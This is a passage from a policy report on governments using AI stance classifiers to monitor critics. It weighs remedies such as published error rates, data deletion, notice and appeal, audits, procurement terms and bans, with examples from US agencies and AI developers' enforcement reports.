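The code mostly named Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. OpenAI could ban the accounts, but the users could keep running Llama on their own computers, where nobody monitors them. They might not lose much accuracy, since a small trained model did well on Li and colleagues' English comments.

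OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes similar later cases. One user wanted help with plans for a social media "probe" that would scan for political, ethnic and religious content, purportedly for a government client. Another asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and got only public information. OpenAI calls these cases a limited snapshot of individuals using ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, reports on several of these cases, which involved governments around the world. The cases show that developers enforce their rules against some governments, but not how many operations they miss. Anthropic's *System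 Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that total covers violations of all its policies.

A government can also press a developer to relax its rules. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated log of changes to companies' terms.

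### The complaint from conservative media

American conservatives have also complained about officials and labelling software. In December 2023 two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, joined the state of Texas in suing over the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office meant to counter foreign propaganda. They alleged that the office had funded and promoted private tools for suppressing American speech. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer writes in The Federalist (2026) that two of the services it promoted, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, had branded both outlets unreliable or risky, which cost them advertising revenue.

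On 1 April 2026 the two sides filed a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. Its central provision, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Daily Wire, Trump State Department Resolve Censorship Claims* (2026), bars the State Department from using technology to knowingly suppress or demonetise Americans' protected speech. According to The Federalist, the department also may not recommend such tools to others, fund their development or share the assessments that the office compiled. It must confirm its compliance every year. The Daily Wire's *State Dept reaches censorship settlement with Daily Wire* adds that staff must receive First Amendment training in 2030 and 2035.

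The documents that came out during the lawsuit are the strongest part of the plaintiffs' case. According to The Federalist's *Government-Funded Censor Told State Dept. Its Testing Wouldn’t Focus On U.S. Audiences* (2026), staff assured a State Department official that testing on their platform would not focus on U.S. audiences, then funded a trial aimed at The Blaze, a media outlet in Texas. If that is right, the office broke its own stated limit. Under President Biden, the department maintained that it had targeted only foreign misinformation.

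The parties settled without a court deciding who was right. By then, the defendant was an administration that had closed the office and agreed with the plaintiffs. The Justice Department's announcement describes the claims as allegations but quotes officials who treat them as proven. The settlement therefore shows what the State Department has promised, but it is much weaker evidence of what the office did or intended.

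The conservative outlets had much the same worry as the unions, that a government was using private software to single out people for their opinions, although a reliability rating for a news site is not a stance label. The harm to the outlets also came indirectly, through advertisers, which makes the government's part in it hard to prove.

The decree binds only one department and protects only Americans and domestic media. It would not stop the same department from cancelling a foreign student's visa over a post, as it had done after Charlie Kirk's murder six months earlier.

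### Error rates, purpose limits and deletion

Publishing a classifier's error rates for each group of writers would show whether it misreads a dialect or its vendor exaggerates its accuracy. These rates are cheap to produce. If two people each label 1,000 harmless posts from each of five groups, at 30 seconds a post, the work takes about 83 hours and costs about $1,700 at $20 an hour. Finding the posts costs more. If 1.6% of posts are in a particular dialect, as in the P-Stance data, someone has to screen about 62,500 to find 1,000, which takes about 520 hours and costs about $10,400 at the same speed and wage. Both sums are small compared with what ICE agreed to pay Amivero.

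The nearest precedent for a public test of stance classifiers is in face recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 algorithms and found that many wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A similar test for stance would be limited by X's rules, which let developers share post IDs but not publish the text in bulk. Others could retrieve the text from X, but the test would shrink as users deleted their posts. Error rates also don't measure whether the choice of targets is one-sided or whether an official treats an opinion as a threat.

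Limiting the purposes for which agencies may use the data would address some of these problems. It would stop a health ministry from passing its critics' names to the police, and a court or an inspector could enforce the limit. But an agency might then be unable to use information it holds that could help solve a crime. Enforcing the limit also requires records of who searched for what, which the trial version of Digital Stakeout in Oregon did not keep.

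Limits on how data can be used last only as long as the government keeps them in place. The US census has one of the strictest in force, and staff who disclose a person's answers can go to prison. But Congress lifted the protection in 1942, and the Census Bureau gave the army figures that helped it find and intern Japanese Americans.

Deletion is a stronger protection, because a later government cannot repurpose deleted data. It would have removed most of the 66 entries on John Catt. X requires developers to delete a post within 24 hours of a written request from its author, and a developer that loses access must delete everything. But authors seldom know which vendors hold their posts, and it is unclear whether the rule covers a stance label derived from a post or a report already sent to an agency.

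Deleting everything would also destroy the evidence of mistakes. A person refused a visa could not show what the software had flagged, and nobody could measure its errors. An agency could avoid most of these problems by deleting unflagged posts at once, keeping flagged ones only while a case is open, and giving a small random sample to an outside body that may use it only for testing.

### Notice, appeal and audit

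If agencies told people that they had opened a file on them, people could correct mistakes that no reviewer would notice, such as being recorded as supporting a petition they shared but disagree with. Immediate notice would also warn people who are planning violence. American wiretap law handles that problem by delaying the notice. Investigators must normally tell the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days of the end of the tap, though a judge can postpone this.

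Notifying people of every flag would be a poor remedy. In the earlier example of a million posts, an agency would send letters about 107,000 posts, most of them flagged by mistake, and letters meant to protect people would frighten many into silence. Notice makes more sense when an official opens a file or makes a decision. There should be far fewer people to notify by then, and if there are not, that is a useful warning.

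To appeal a decision, people need to know about it and the reasons for it. For years, Americans on the No Fly List could ask the government to review their cases but could not learn whether they were on the list or why. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this process was unconstitutional, and the government agreed to tell citizens and permanent residents more. A stance label would be easier to appeal if the file cited particular posts, as the PolitiSky24 system does, than if it gave a score based on whom the person follows. Handling appeals would mainly take staff time, and it would also mean giving up some secrecy. Appeals can't measure a system's error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample and those with the most to fear may stay quiet.

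Independent audits could find problems that appeals miss, including a one-sided choice of targets, if the auditor can see the target definitions and search records. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to publish the results. Researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits. One reason is that the law lets employers decide whether it covers their software. An agency could avoid audits in the same way by calling its classifier a search tool. Security agencies can fairly object to publishing everything, but an inspector general with the right clearance could read the search terms and publish only the error rates and a verdict on the targets.

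### Procurement terms and bans

A government can demand the most from a vendor before it signs a contract. ICE let its contractor write its own quality plan. It could have fixed the wording of the target, forbidden model changes without a new test, and required a log of every search, proof that each platform had approved the use, and a monthly check of 500 random flags. The check would take one reader about four hours and measure a precision of 7% to within about two percentage points. Amsterdam has written standard clauses that require the city's algorithm suppliers to explain how their systems work, and the EU has published model clauses based on them. Such terms may raise prices and put off some bidders, and they protect people only if the buyer wants an accurate and limited system.

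A ban does not depend on the buyer's good intentions. It is also the only measure here that directly addresses an accurate list of lawful critics. Its drawbacks would be greatest if it were broad. For example, the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would stop police from using AI to detect rising hostility across a city, even if the results named no one.

Agencies can also get around bans. San Francisco forbade its police to use face recognition in 2019, and The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A ban on stance lists would have to cover buying the results or getting them from others, as well as running the software.

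A narrower version could copy the distinction X already makes for developers, letting public bodies count opinions without storing personal data but barring them from inferring or recording a named person's political stance. They could still investigate a threat and keep the threatening post as evidence. Officials would argue that they sometimes need to record a stance to explain a motive, as prosecutors did in Wisconsin v. Mitchell. An exception for people already under investigation for a specific crime would meet that need, though an agency could abuse it by opening investigations on weak grounds.
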